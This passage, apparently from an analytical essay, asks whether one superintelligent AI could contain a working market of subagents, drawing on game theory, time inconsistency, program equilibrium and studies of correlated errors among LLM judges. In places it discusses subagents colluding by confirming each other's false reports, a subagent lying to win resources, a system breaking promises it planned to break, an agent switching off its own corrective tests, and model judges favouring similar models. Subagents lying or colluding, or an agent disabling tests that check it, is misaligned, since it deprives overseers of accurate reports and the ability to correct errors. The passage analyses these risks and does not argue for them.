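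The weights were the same in both columns of each row, so the difference came from the instructions. A group of GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies did nearly as badly as the rules allowed, while a group of Gemini's did fairly well, so the model matters as well as the instructions.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users with higher scores. This is close to an internal market that multiplies its highest-scoring subagents. After 2,000 rounds of copying, groups of four still did reasonably well, but groups of 64 did very badly. In the table, 0% is the worst total the game's rules allow and 100% is the best.

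| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a renewable resource | 91% | 15% |

This is partly because a contributor gets less back in a large group. In the common fund game, someone who gives up 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more. A few happen to consist entirely of cooperative players, and these groups do so well that other users copy their members.

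This suggests that a designer could reduce the conflict by rewarding teams instead of individuals. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes earlier work consistent with this. When researchers selected prompts by how well each individual scored, the prompts evolved towards selfish play, but when they selected whole groups, the prompts continued to favour cooperation. However, a team score makes it harder to tell which member did the useful work, whereas Baum's economy could reward a single program for a single step.

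Willis and colleagues deliberately made cooperation difficult. Their players were anonymous, could not communicate and could not change their strategies during a game. A single AI could read its subagents' code and let them talk to one another. The results therefore show the effects of unrestrained selection by individual score, and may have little bearing on a system with good internal communication.

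### Good intentions still need coordination

The same experiments show that subagents with a shared goal may still work together badly. In the disaster game, a group of four needs two contributors to prevent the disaster. Each contributor gives up 1, and if the group succeeds, every member gains 2. The group's total is highest when exactly two contribute:

| Number who contribute | Group total |
|---|---|
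| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 |

Four copies that all want the best total, but cannot agree on who should contribute, may all contribute and end up with 8 instead of 10. Group-minded strategies did contribute too often in this game. In the resource game, groups of 64 that all used Gemini's group-minded strategies reached only about half the possible score. Subagents that could talk would presumably solve the first problem by choosing two contributors. Neither failure comes from weaker incentives, so an owner could not correct them by offering better rewards.

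### Does training make copies cooperative?

Some models seem to cooperate more readily than others, whatever their instructions. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) placed models in a social dilemma and found that they divided into a selfish type and an altruistic type. The researchers attributed this division to the models themselves because it persisted when the prompts varied. This does not necessarily conflict with the findings of Willis and colleagues, since training may give a model a default attitude that a direct instruction to be selfish can still override.

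*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a related 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes. Their agents played a game of giving to one another over ten generations, and the best-scoring half of each generation survived and passed on advice to new agents. Under the same rules, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and showed no reliable increase among those built on Gemini 1.5. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that models may tend to rewrite strategies in a particular direction as they pass them on, and that their experiment could not separate this from the effect of selection.

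More reasoning may not make a model more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. By Long and Teplica's account, the study tested seven models over 15 rounds, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series often kept their points while the others mostly cooperated. This is a reason to doubt that greater intelligence would remove conflict between subagents. Keeping one's points is the right choice for a player that cares only about its own score. Better reasoning would help a subagent pursue whatever goal it has, which makes the choice of goal more important.

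Subagents that cooperate well with one another can also work against the whole, for example by confirming each other's false reports. This kind of cooperation can be worse for an owner than rivalry, because rivals have some reason to expose one another.

### The same instruction can create different aims

Copies with identical weights and the same instruction can still have different goals. The instruction "maximise your own score" refers to a different score for each copy, so the copies may compete even if they agree about every fact. The instruction "maximise the firm's profit" refers to the same quantity for all of them.

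Suppose two copies each run a department, and one spare hour of computing time would earn 10 in the first department and 14 in the second. If both copies want the firm to earn as much as possible, the first will truthfully report 10 and let the second have the hour. If the system scores each copy on its own department's earnings, the first gains by claiming that it could earn 15. The second could expose the lie only if it knew enough about the first department. The system then has to check their claims, which is some of the work that a firm made of copies was supposed to avoid.

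Patel is right about copies whose goal is the firm's success, if designers can build them. His argument is weaker for the version of his firm in which departments compete for capital and computing power based on their performance. This competition is likely to cause conflict if the firm trains or selects its copies according to their departments' results, though it need not if the departments only report honestly on what they could do with more resources. The copies would also stop being identical once each had learned from different work.

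Scoring subagents separately would recreate a version of the supplier's problem. A simple program like Baum's cannot foresee that the system will take its winnings, so it would keep making savings until it ran out of money and the system deleted it. A more intelligent subagent could predict the loss and, like the supplier, stop earlier, even though it does not get tired or mind extra work.

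## Whether a single agent can bind itself not to intervene

If a subagent can predict that the system will take its winnings, it stops earning them. To keep it working, the system has to promise not to take them, and the subagent has to believe the promise. A single AI looks worse placed than any human owner to make such a promise believable. A manager whose owner breaks her word can sue for unpaid wages or resign, but a subagent has no court above the system and nowhere else to work. The system can also rewrite the subagent and watch everything it does.

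Breaking the promise will often also look sensible, as it does to Crémer's well-meaning owner. Suppose a subagent can again save the whole system 50 by using computing time worth 5. As a reward, the system promises it ten extra hours of computing time, which the subagent would use to produce results worth 10. After the subagent has found the saving, the system notices that a rival subagent could use the same ten hours to produce results worth 14.

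| What happens | Saving minus its cost | Value of the ten hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subagent expects nothing and finds no saving | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| The subagent believes the promise, and the system keeps it | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| The subagent believes the promise, and the system breaks it | 45 | 14 | 59 |

When payment is due, breaking the promise gains 4. A subagent that cares about its own score foresees this, and the system ends up with 14.

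### Time inconsistency

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and Milgrom and Roberts saw it in a manager's rule against lobbying. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even a government that wants the best for everyone, understands the economy and looks far ahead can fail because of it.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. Say that building there is worth 20 to the builders, that a flood would cost them 80, and that dams to prevent it would cost taxpayers 50. If the government would never build the dams, nobody would risk losing 80 to gain 20. But once the houses are there, spending 50 to save 80 is the right decision. The builders know this, so they build, the government pays for the dams, and the country is 30 worse off. Announcing that there will be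 no dams does not help, because everyone can see that the government will want to build them once the houses are there.

In general terms, let x₁ be what people do first, π₂ what the government does afterwards, and S the welfare of society. When the government chooses π₂, people have already acted, so it leaves out

(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on S).

People chose x₁ based on the π₂ they expected, so the omission matters. Choosing what is best at each moment gives the best overall result only if one of the two effects is zero.

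Kydland and Prescott wrote about governments, but their condition suggests when a single AI would escape the problem. If subagents share the system's goal, they already choose x₁ to make S as large as possible. A small change in x₁ would then not raise S, so the second effect is zero and the system can overrule them freely. If subagents have scores of their own, they do not choose x₁ in this way, and the system needs some way to bind itself.

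If Kydland and Prescott are right, greater intelligence would not solve this problem. They simulated a government that kept adjusting a tax credit for investment. Firms adapted to each change, economists revised their estimates of how firms behave, and the government adjusted the credit again. In one run, the economy became steadier for two rounds, then deteriorated until it was clearly performing worse than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the economy swung more widely with every round. The simulated economy was invented, and its government made a mistake that a superintelligence would avoid, since it assumed each time that firms would go on behaving as before. But Kydland and Prescott argue that predicting the firms' reactions would not rescue the method, because a planner who predicts perfectly but still does what is best at each moment will still build dams once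 people have built houses on the flood plain.

Their remedy was for governments to follow rules instead of deciding case by case. They wrote that governments lack any mechanism that makes future policymakers consider how their choices affect what people do today.

### An agent that keeps its plans

Some philosophers think a rational agent can supply this mechanism by itself. Edward McClennen, for example, recommends what he calls resolute choice. *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions* (Fumagalli, 2021) describes a resolute agent as one that works out at the start which course of action is best as a whole and then sticks to it. Other theorists recommend working out what one will want to do at the end and planning backwards from there. In the example above, a system that plans backwards gets 14 and a resolute one gets 55.

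In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier defends a similar view with a story about two farmers. One farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once his own crops are in, he has nothing to gain by returning the help. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and can see this, so she doesn't help him, and each of them harvests alone.

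Gauthier thinks the first farmer has reasoned badly and should compare whole courses of action. The best one he can choose is to promise sincerely and then help. Promising sincerely and then not helping would be better still, but he cannot plan it, because a promise he plans to break is not sincere. The system cannot get its 59 for the same reason, provided its subagents can tell what it intends.

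Under Gauthier's test, a resolute agent has to keep a promise only if keeping it leaves the agent better off than if it had never made any commitment. Keeping the promise gives the system 55, while making no promise would have given it 14, so the promise passes. Suppose something unexpected happens that would let the rival turn the ten hours into 70. Keeping the promise still gives 55, but a system that had promised nothing would have 70, so the promise has turned out to be foolish and the system may break it.

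Another of Gauthier's examples shows how such exceptions can lead the other person to reject a promise. Mutual help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to a farmer and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Mutual help is worth 6.4 on average, so he would like to promise it, but he would break his promise if it turned out to be worth nothing to him. His neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help, nothing if he doesn't, and 9 if she never helps him. Since he would return her help only 80% of the time, helping him is worth 8 to her on average, which is less than 9, so she refuses.

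Gauthier proposes committing to a policy and judging it as a whole. Suppose the rival's use of the hours is worth 14 nine times in ten and 70 the tenth time. A system that always keeps its promises gets 55 each time, while one that never makes any gets 19.6 on average. The first system should therefore keep its word even the tenth time, although it would have done better that time without a promise.

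Threats are harder to justify than promises. If a threat fails, carrying it out leaves the agent worse off than if it had never made the threat. Gauthier therefore withdrew his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence in its original form, and concluded that only a wider policy could make carrying out a threat rational. This matters for Crémer's owner, who relies on the threat of dismissal. It suggests that a single agent may find it easier to keep a promise to protect a subagent's winnings than to maintain a threat to delete a good subagent for bad luck.

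### The objection to keeping a plan

Critics reply that nothing the farmer does now can change whether his neighbour helped him. Fumagalli cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that an agent should rank only the options still under its control. On this view, the earlier plan may explain why the farmer feels bound, but it gives him no reason to spend a week working in his neighbour's field.

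Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates the objection. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. He pays before you have to drink it, and you keep the money even if you change your mind. Kavka thought that you would then have no reason to drink, and that because you know this now, you cannot form the intention. You might get the money by falsely convincing yourself that you will have a reason to drink. The critic can recommend this and still say that drinking would be irrational.

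Gauthier answers the critic that we should judge a way of making decisions by everything it brings about, including the opportunities it opens. Most people would agree to spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin in the morning, if this were the only way to get the million. Making up one's mind to drink achieves the same result without the night on the couch. Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

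Fumagalli adds a version in which you get the million by intending to give back one dollar of it the next day. It would be odd to say that no rational person could intend that. But he thinks Gauthier goes too far in claiming that a rational agent can always form such an intention. Whether it can depends on how well it controls its intentions and how much is at stake.

The one-dollar version weakens the critic's position without refuting it, because someone who already has the million still gains nothing by handing over the dollar. A designer does not need to settle which side is right about rationality, because both agree that an agent can benefit from being the kind that keeps its word. If engineers can build such a system, its subagents will work for it whether or not philosophers consider it rational.

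Whether it would stay that way is a harder question. Gauthier's critic concedes that a person cannot arrange to hold one view of rationality today and another tomorrow. If she could, others would realise it and would not rely on her promise, however sincerely she made it. A system that can rewrite itself may be able to do this. People also tend to keep an intention once they have formed it, which Fumagalli treats as a fact of psychology and not a demand of reason. A mind that can revise its intentions instantly and without effort may lack this tendency.

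Gauthier also limits his argument to people who are poor at deceiving others. A superintelligence could easily be able to read its subagents perfectly while they understand very little of it. It could then make a promise it planned from the start to break, and Gauthier's argument would give it no reason not to. The subagents therefore need some way to check what the system intends.

### Promises written in code

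Computer programs can sometimes provide such a check. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers two programmers who must each decide whether to share disk space. If both share, each gains 3, and if both refuse, each gains 1. If only one shares, he gains nothing and the other gains 4. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and gain 1 each.

Now each programmer submits a program to make the decision for him, and each program can read the other's text. Both submit this one:

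1. Compare the other program's text with this program's own text.
2. If the two are identical, share.
3. If they differ in any way, refuse.

The two texts match, so both programs share, and each programmer gets 3. A programmer who had submitted a different text would have got at most 1, because the other program would not have shared. Neither can gain by changing his program, and Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. The programmers meet only once, so the result does not depend on repeated dealings.

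He proves a similar result for any number of players. Programs that read one another can sustain any possible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as he could secure if all the others turned against him. Some of these outcomes are bad. Two programs that always refuse to cooperate are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The comparison is literal, so a program that behaves identically but contains one extra space would count as different.

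A superintelligence could use this idea by publishing the code that pays its subagents. A subagent would read the code and look for savings only if it would be paid for them. This use is an inference from Tennenholtz's result, and its timing differs from his setting. His two programs choose in parallel, and then the game ends. The subagent finds a saving first and collects its reward later, so the code it read must still be in place when payment is due.

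Somebody has to guarantee that the programs the players submit are the ones that run. In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer runs them, and no player can swap his program after seeing the other's choice. In a single AI, the system controls the computer. It could add a line of code forbidding any replacement, but it also controls whatever enforces that line, and it could even rewrite the part of the subagent that checks. Similarly, Lenat put some code beyond the reach of Eurisko's rules, but he could still change it himself.

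The guarantor could be an outside organisation that holds the only key to the payment code, or a piece of hardware that the system cannot change. The organisation would act as the court that the system was supposed to lack. Either guarantor would make the promise reliable by removing a decision from the system's control.

### Choosing not to look

The system might instead make interference less tempting by knowing less about its subagents, like Crémer's arm's-length owner. The earlier illustration of his model also works for subagents, with deletion in place of dismissal. If the system checks the ability of a random fifth of its subagents, effort is still worth 32 to the good ones and costs them 30, so they make the effort.

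However, after a bad result the system will want to look at the remaining four fifths, since otherwise it may delete good subagents that were merely unlucky. If the subagents expect this, they gain nothing from effort. A rule against looking is another promise, which the system will want to break after a bad result.

The system could permanently keep itself from seeing its subagents' work, for example by having them work in encrypted memory and destroying the key. It would then have no promise to break, but it also couldn't use the information for other purposes, such as noticing when two research teams are repeating each other's tests. An AI may also find it hard to stay ignorant, because it could run a fresh copy of a subagent on the same problem and watch what the copy does.

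### Control or restraint

These sources suggest a dilemma, though they do not establish it. If the system can still override a subagent, the subagent has some reason to doubt the system's promise not to intervene. If the system cannot override it, the subagent is to that extent independent, and the system is less unified. An AI that gave up all control over its subagents' resources would have a real market among them but would no longer be a single agent.

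A resolute system is the best counterexample, because it can override its subagents but does not. It also need not give up the 4 in the first example. It could give the ten hours to the rival and credit the subagent with what the subagent would have earned from them. The system would then have its 59, and the subagent would be no worse off. Williamson thought such promises required a costless arbiter, but a resolute system that knows the facts does not need one. If the subagents were also right to trust it, the third step of Williamson's argument would work and one agent could contain a market.

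So a system that can override its subagents can still make a credible promise not to, provided they have good evidence that it will keep the promise. They could look at its past conduct, but a system waiting for a large enough prize would have the same record as a resolute one. They could read its code, but they might not understand the code of a far more capable mind, and even if they did, they would know only how it decides today. Resolve therefore weakens the dilemma without removing it, and how much remains depends on whether a mind that can rewrite itself can have a stable character.

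Restraint can also be partial. Kydland and Prescott suggest that a majority of workers might want a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because people who expect to keep their savings save more, and the additional capital raises wages. The workers would keep their other powers. Similarly, a system could lock its subagents' accounts but keep the right to change their work. In the supplier example, the owner could still coordinate the two schedules, and so gain her 10, but could not touch the manager's receipts. She would have fewer ways to break her word, though she could still harm him by giving him only worthless jobs, and someone would still have to set a price for any part that has no market price.

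The restraint could also depend on circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, an article on Kydland and Prescott's work, points out that a rule can prescribe in advance different responses to different situations. A system might bind itself to move computing time only when a rival's use is worth at least five times as much. The subagent could then work out beforehand how often it would lose its reward. A superintelligence could write far longer rules than any lawyer, but it would still face Grossman and Hart's problem whenever something happened that the rules did not cover. A general exception for emergencies would not solve this, because the system would decide what counts as an emergency.

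Delaying changes to the rules may preserve the most unity. Kydland and Prescott propose that new rules for taxes, spending and money take effect only after two years, and that the rules be simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker breaks them. Suppose any change to an AI's payment code takes effect 30 days after the system announces it. If a subagent can find its saving and collect its reward within 30 days, that reward is safe whatever the system decides in the meantime. The system still makes the final decision and can change anything with 30 days' notice. Requiring the subagents' consent to every change would instead give them a permanent veto.

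A delay still needs a lock that the system cannot open early, so the question of who guarantees the code remains. A delay also protects only work that produces results quickly. On a 90-day project, the system could announce a change on the tenth day and withhold the reward on the ninetieth. Research that takes ten years would need a lock of about ten years, during which the system would probably learn many things that made it regret the lock.

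## Whether internal competition still tests ideas

Even if the subagents trust the system and work as hard as independent firms would, their competition is of little use if the wrong ones win. In a market, a bakery closes when customers stop buying its bread, whatever the baker and his rivals think of it. Inside a single agent, the system itself decides what counts as winning, and it can keep the losers running.

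Suppose the system asks its subagents to design a battery and scores their designs in a simulation. One design would really last 1,000 charges and another 900, but the simulation doesn't model a slow leak in the second and predicts 1,200, so the second wins. Adding subagents probably makes this worse, because they will search for whatever the simulation leaves out. If two firms had made the batteries, customers whose batteries died early would have bought from the other firm next time.

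### A fast planner and a slow test

Patel took the idea that planning needs a slower outside test from Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which describes two levels of learning. An inner planner makes everyday decisions using internal measures such as the number of daily users. It learns quickly but may learn the wrong thing. A slow outer test, such as bankruptcy for a firm or death for an animal, removes planners whose measures have drifted too far from reality.

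Gwern imagines a business owner who makes millions or billions of decisions over many years and whose only feedback is whether the firm goes bankrupt. If it does, she cannot tell whether the cause was a bad accountant, the wrong city or a war. The only general way to learn from such feedback is to run a great many firms and see which habits are common among the survivors, which is very slow and expensive.

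Firms plan because a planner that can trace a result back to a decision learns from far fewer attempts. In Gwern's example from AI, a program that builds a model of a moving cart and plans with it can learn to balance a pole on the cart in as few as ten attempts, while standard methods can struggle to learn this in 10,000. Planning needs much more computation, but computation keeps getting cheaper. Companies already plan the movements of car fleets and the work of data centres, with millions of variables, and Gwern sees little sign that they are moving towards internal markets. He adds that a large enough computer could find the best use of everything under the same idealised conditions in which a market would.

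Gwern still does not expect planning to take over the whole economy, because a planner's internal measures are only proxies for the real goal. For example, a firm can add daily users for years and never make a profit. Better planners can rely less on the outer test, but Gwern thinks they should not drop it altogether while the measure might still diverge from the goal. He gives the Soviet Union as an example of an economy without the test.

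Bankruptcy is a fairly weak test in practice. A large retailer like Sears can take decades to fail, and if luck or government favours decide who goes bankrupt, other firms can learn little from the survivors' habits. Good habits also spread slowly because firms cannot copy themselves, though Gwern thinks this may change as firms turn into software. If so, bankruptcies would improve a market of AI firms much faster than they improve today's markets, and an agent that replaced such a market would have to make up for losing that faster improvement.

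### An agent that marks its own work

Gwern does not discuss a superintelligence that owns everything, so applying his account to one is an inference. One of his examples suggests that a single owner can run both levels. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play capture-the-flag in teams. During matches the agents learned from points, which were frequent enough to teach them quickly. But an agent can score many points while its team loses, so after each set of matches the training program replaced agents that had won less with altered copies of agents that had won more. The researchers controlled the whole system, but the rules of the game determined who won each match.

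An agent with no rivals could test its ideas with physical experiments instead. It could build both batteries, run them until they failed and reward the subagent whose battery lasted longer. The leak would show up no matter how much the agent trusted its simulation. Such experiments could test ideas in much of science and engineering, although a battery meant to last twenty years may take a long time to fail.

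The system would also have to accept the results. Gwern retells the physician Paul Brand's experience with patients who could not feel pain and kept injuring themselves. Researchers made gloves and socks that warned the patients of heat and pressure, but the patients ignored the warnings. When the researchers added electric shocks, patients switched the device off before doing something dangerous and switched it on again afterwards. An agent in charge of its own tests could likewise switch one off whenever it felt sure that the test was wrong. It could also find good reasons to rescue a failed project, as Hungarian ministries did under the soft budget constraint. Gwern allows that a superintelligence that could plan every movement flawlessly might not need pain, but an agent that wrongly thought its plans were flawless would switch off the test that could correct it.

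Strategy is harder to test by experiment. In a market, one car maker can bet on batteries and another on hydrogen, and a single agent could fund both bets. But some decisions apply to the whole agent, such as how fast to expand or how much risk of ruin to accept. The agent can try only one option at a time, and if that option proves fatal, no other firm is left to carry on.

There may be no test for questions of value. No experiment can show how to weigh the comfort of people alive today against the prospects of their grandchildren. Markets do not settle this either, since they reflect only what people are able and willing to pay for. But a firm's customers are outside the firm and can refuse what it sells. People would provide a similar check on a superintelligence if they could refuse what it offered or change its instructions, as long as it did not also control what they knew and what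 else they could choose.

### What ten opinions are worth

Where no outside test exists, the system can still ask many subagents and take the majority answer. The benefit depends on whether the subagents make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten subagents answers 70% of questions correctly, and a coin toss settles any tie.

| How the mistakes fall | One judge | Majority of ten | Majority of a thousand |
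|---|---|---|---|
| Every judge errs independently | 70% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| One question in five fools everyone, and other mistakes are independent | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| All judges make the same mistakes | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the second row, adding judges soon stops helping, because no majority can answer a question that fools everyone.

Statisticians convert a panel into an equivalent number of independent votes. Let k be the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. Averaging k independent estimates divides the variance of the error by k. Averaging correlated ones divides it only by

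k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

so this is the number of independent votes the panel is worth. If ρ is 0.4, ten judges are worth 2.2 votes and a thousand are worth 2.5. The value can never exceed 1/ρ.

### How often language models share mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven companies. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected from independent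 judges. Variation in the difficulty of the pairs explained only a small part of this.

Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on such questions. That comparison probably favors people, because the correct answer was defined as whatever most people said, so a large human majority could not be wrong.

Other researchers have found similar overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied a panel of ten models, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) studied a panel of 32. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 configurations of models and prompts to check labels for online shops. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions.

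| Study | Panel | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 models | Not stated | 2.0–2.2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 (from the formula) |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites research in which human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because everyone who thought an event unlikely is wrong when it happens. The human figures also come from a different study, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

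Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A majority vote can also discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

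These results also weaken the case for a market of AI firms. If rival firms run on models with the same misconceptions, they may all make the same bad battery, and customers will have no better one to buy. Several superintelligences trained on much the same data might therefore test ideas little better than one, although an outsider who found a better design could still take their customers.

Copies of one model are the closest thing to subagents of a single agent that has been measured. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had copies play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and judge what a teammate was thinking. The three copies watching a teammate were all wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, partly because some teammates were hard for any model to read. After allowing for that, copies of two smaller models failed together no more often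 than expected, but copies of the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 still did so 1.66 times as often as expected. If stronger models continue to share more errors, that is worrying for a superintelligence, but a handful of models is too few to establish that they will.

### Debate inside one model

The study of debate-like reasoning that Evans and his co-authors cited is *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, by Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026). They gave 8,262 problems in subjects such as logic, mathematics and science to the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and to four ordinary chat models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the written reasoning and counted the question-and-answer exchanges, changes of perspective, conflicts between views and reconciliations of views within it.

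The share of responses containing both questions and answers to them was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base. For changes of perspective, the gap was 21 points. The comparison allowed for the greater length of R1's reasoning. To check whether a language model can recognise separate voices in a single text, the researchers tested Gemini on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers closely tracked the real numbers.

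The researchers tested whether this style of reasoning helps by altering the internal activity of a smaller model derived from R1. They strengthened a pattern that often accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", while the model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle asks for 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% and made the model check its results and abandon failed attempts more often. Reversing the intervention lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

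In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small model on these puzzles, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and its self-questioning and conflicts between viewpoints increased although nothing rewarded them directly. Before this training, the researchers also had some models imitate examples of dialogue and others imitate examples of a single voice reasoning correctly. After 40 steps of training, the dialogue group reached 38% and the single-voice group 28%. With another small model the gap was larger, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps. But the first model eventually caught up even without examples of either kind.

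The interventions make this better evidence than a comparison of written reasoning alone, though the models in the training experiments were small and, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the tasks were simple. The model can also check its answers to the puzzles reliably, by doing the sum and seeing whether it makes 32. Debate may help it think of more attempts while it uses arithmetic to reject the bad ones. The results do not show that debate would expose a mistake shared by every voice.

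Kohli's sentence questions offer no such check, and extra reasoning did not help on them. When the nine models reasoned in writing before answering, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the majority's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. This does not contradict the puzzle results, because Kohli compared separate models rather than voices within one. But it suggests that more thinking can lead judges towards the same wrong answer.

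### Disagreement by design

A defender of the single agent can reply that markets produce variety largely by accident, while one agent could produce it deliberately. It could train subagents on different data, give them different methods and reward some for attacking the leading plan. Evans and his co-authors also want AI systems with built-in devil's advocates.

Telling copies to play different characters seems to achieve little. In *Social Chain of Thought* (2026), the error correlation between copies of one model was 0.690 when they had the same character and 0.648 when they had different ones. By the formula above, that difference raises the worth of ten copies from 1.4 votes to 1.5. A sceptical role sometimes did more. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the correlation between a sceptic's errors and an advocate's was 0.29 on one set of questions but 0.98 on another.

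Models that differ in more than their instructions do better. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families, and the whole panel beat every individual judge even though it was worth only 2.6 independent votes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a vote among independently trained models can pick out correct answers better than a model trained to grade each step of a solution. Its analysis predicts that the benefit depends mainly on the models making different mistakes.

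Li and colleagues provide the most direct support for deliberately building varied panels. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. This raised their measure of panel diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The accuracy gain is small, but it shows that a weaker judge can help a panel more than another strong one that makes the same mistakes as the other members.

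A contest that rewards subagents for their individual scores would tend to remove such judges, and the system's own preferences might do the same. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models acting as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. A system that used copies of itself as judges could therefore gradually and unintentionally defund the subagents most likely to notice its errors.

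Convincing evidence for the reply would come from a single system that produced varied subagents and tested them on questions it had not used to choose them. The subagents' errors would need to be much less correlated than those of ordinary copies, and their majority would need to beat the best subagent by a clear margin. That advantage would have to survive many rounds of the system deciding which subagents to fund. It would also have to last as the system became more capable, since stronger models have so far tended to share more mistakes. Researchers could run this experiment on a small scale now, but only with questions whose answers they already know. On questions of value, they could not identify the errors, so they could not tell whether the errors were independent.
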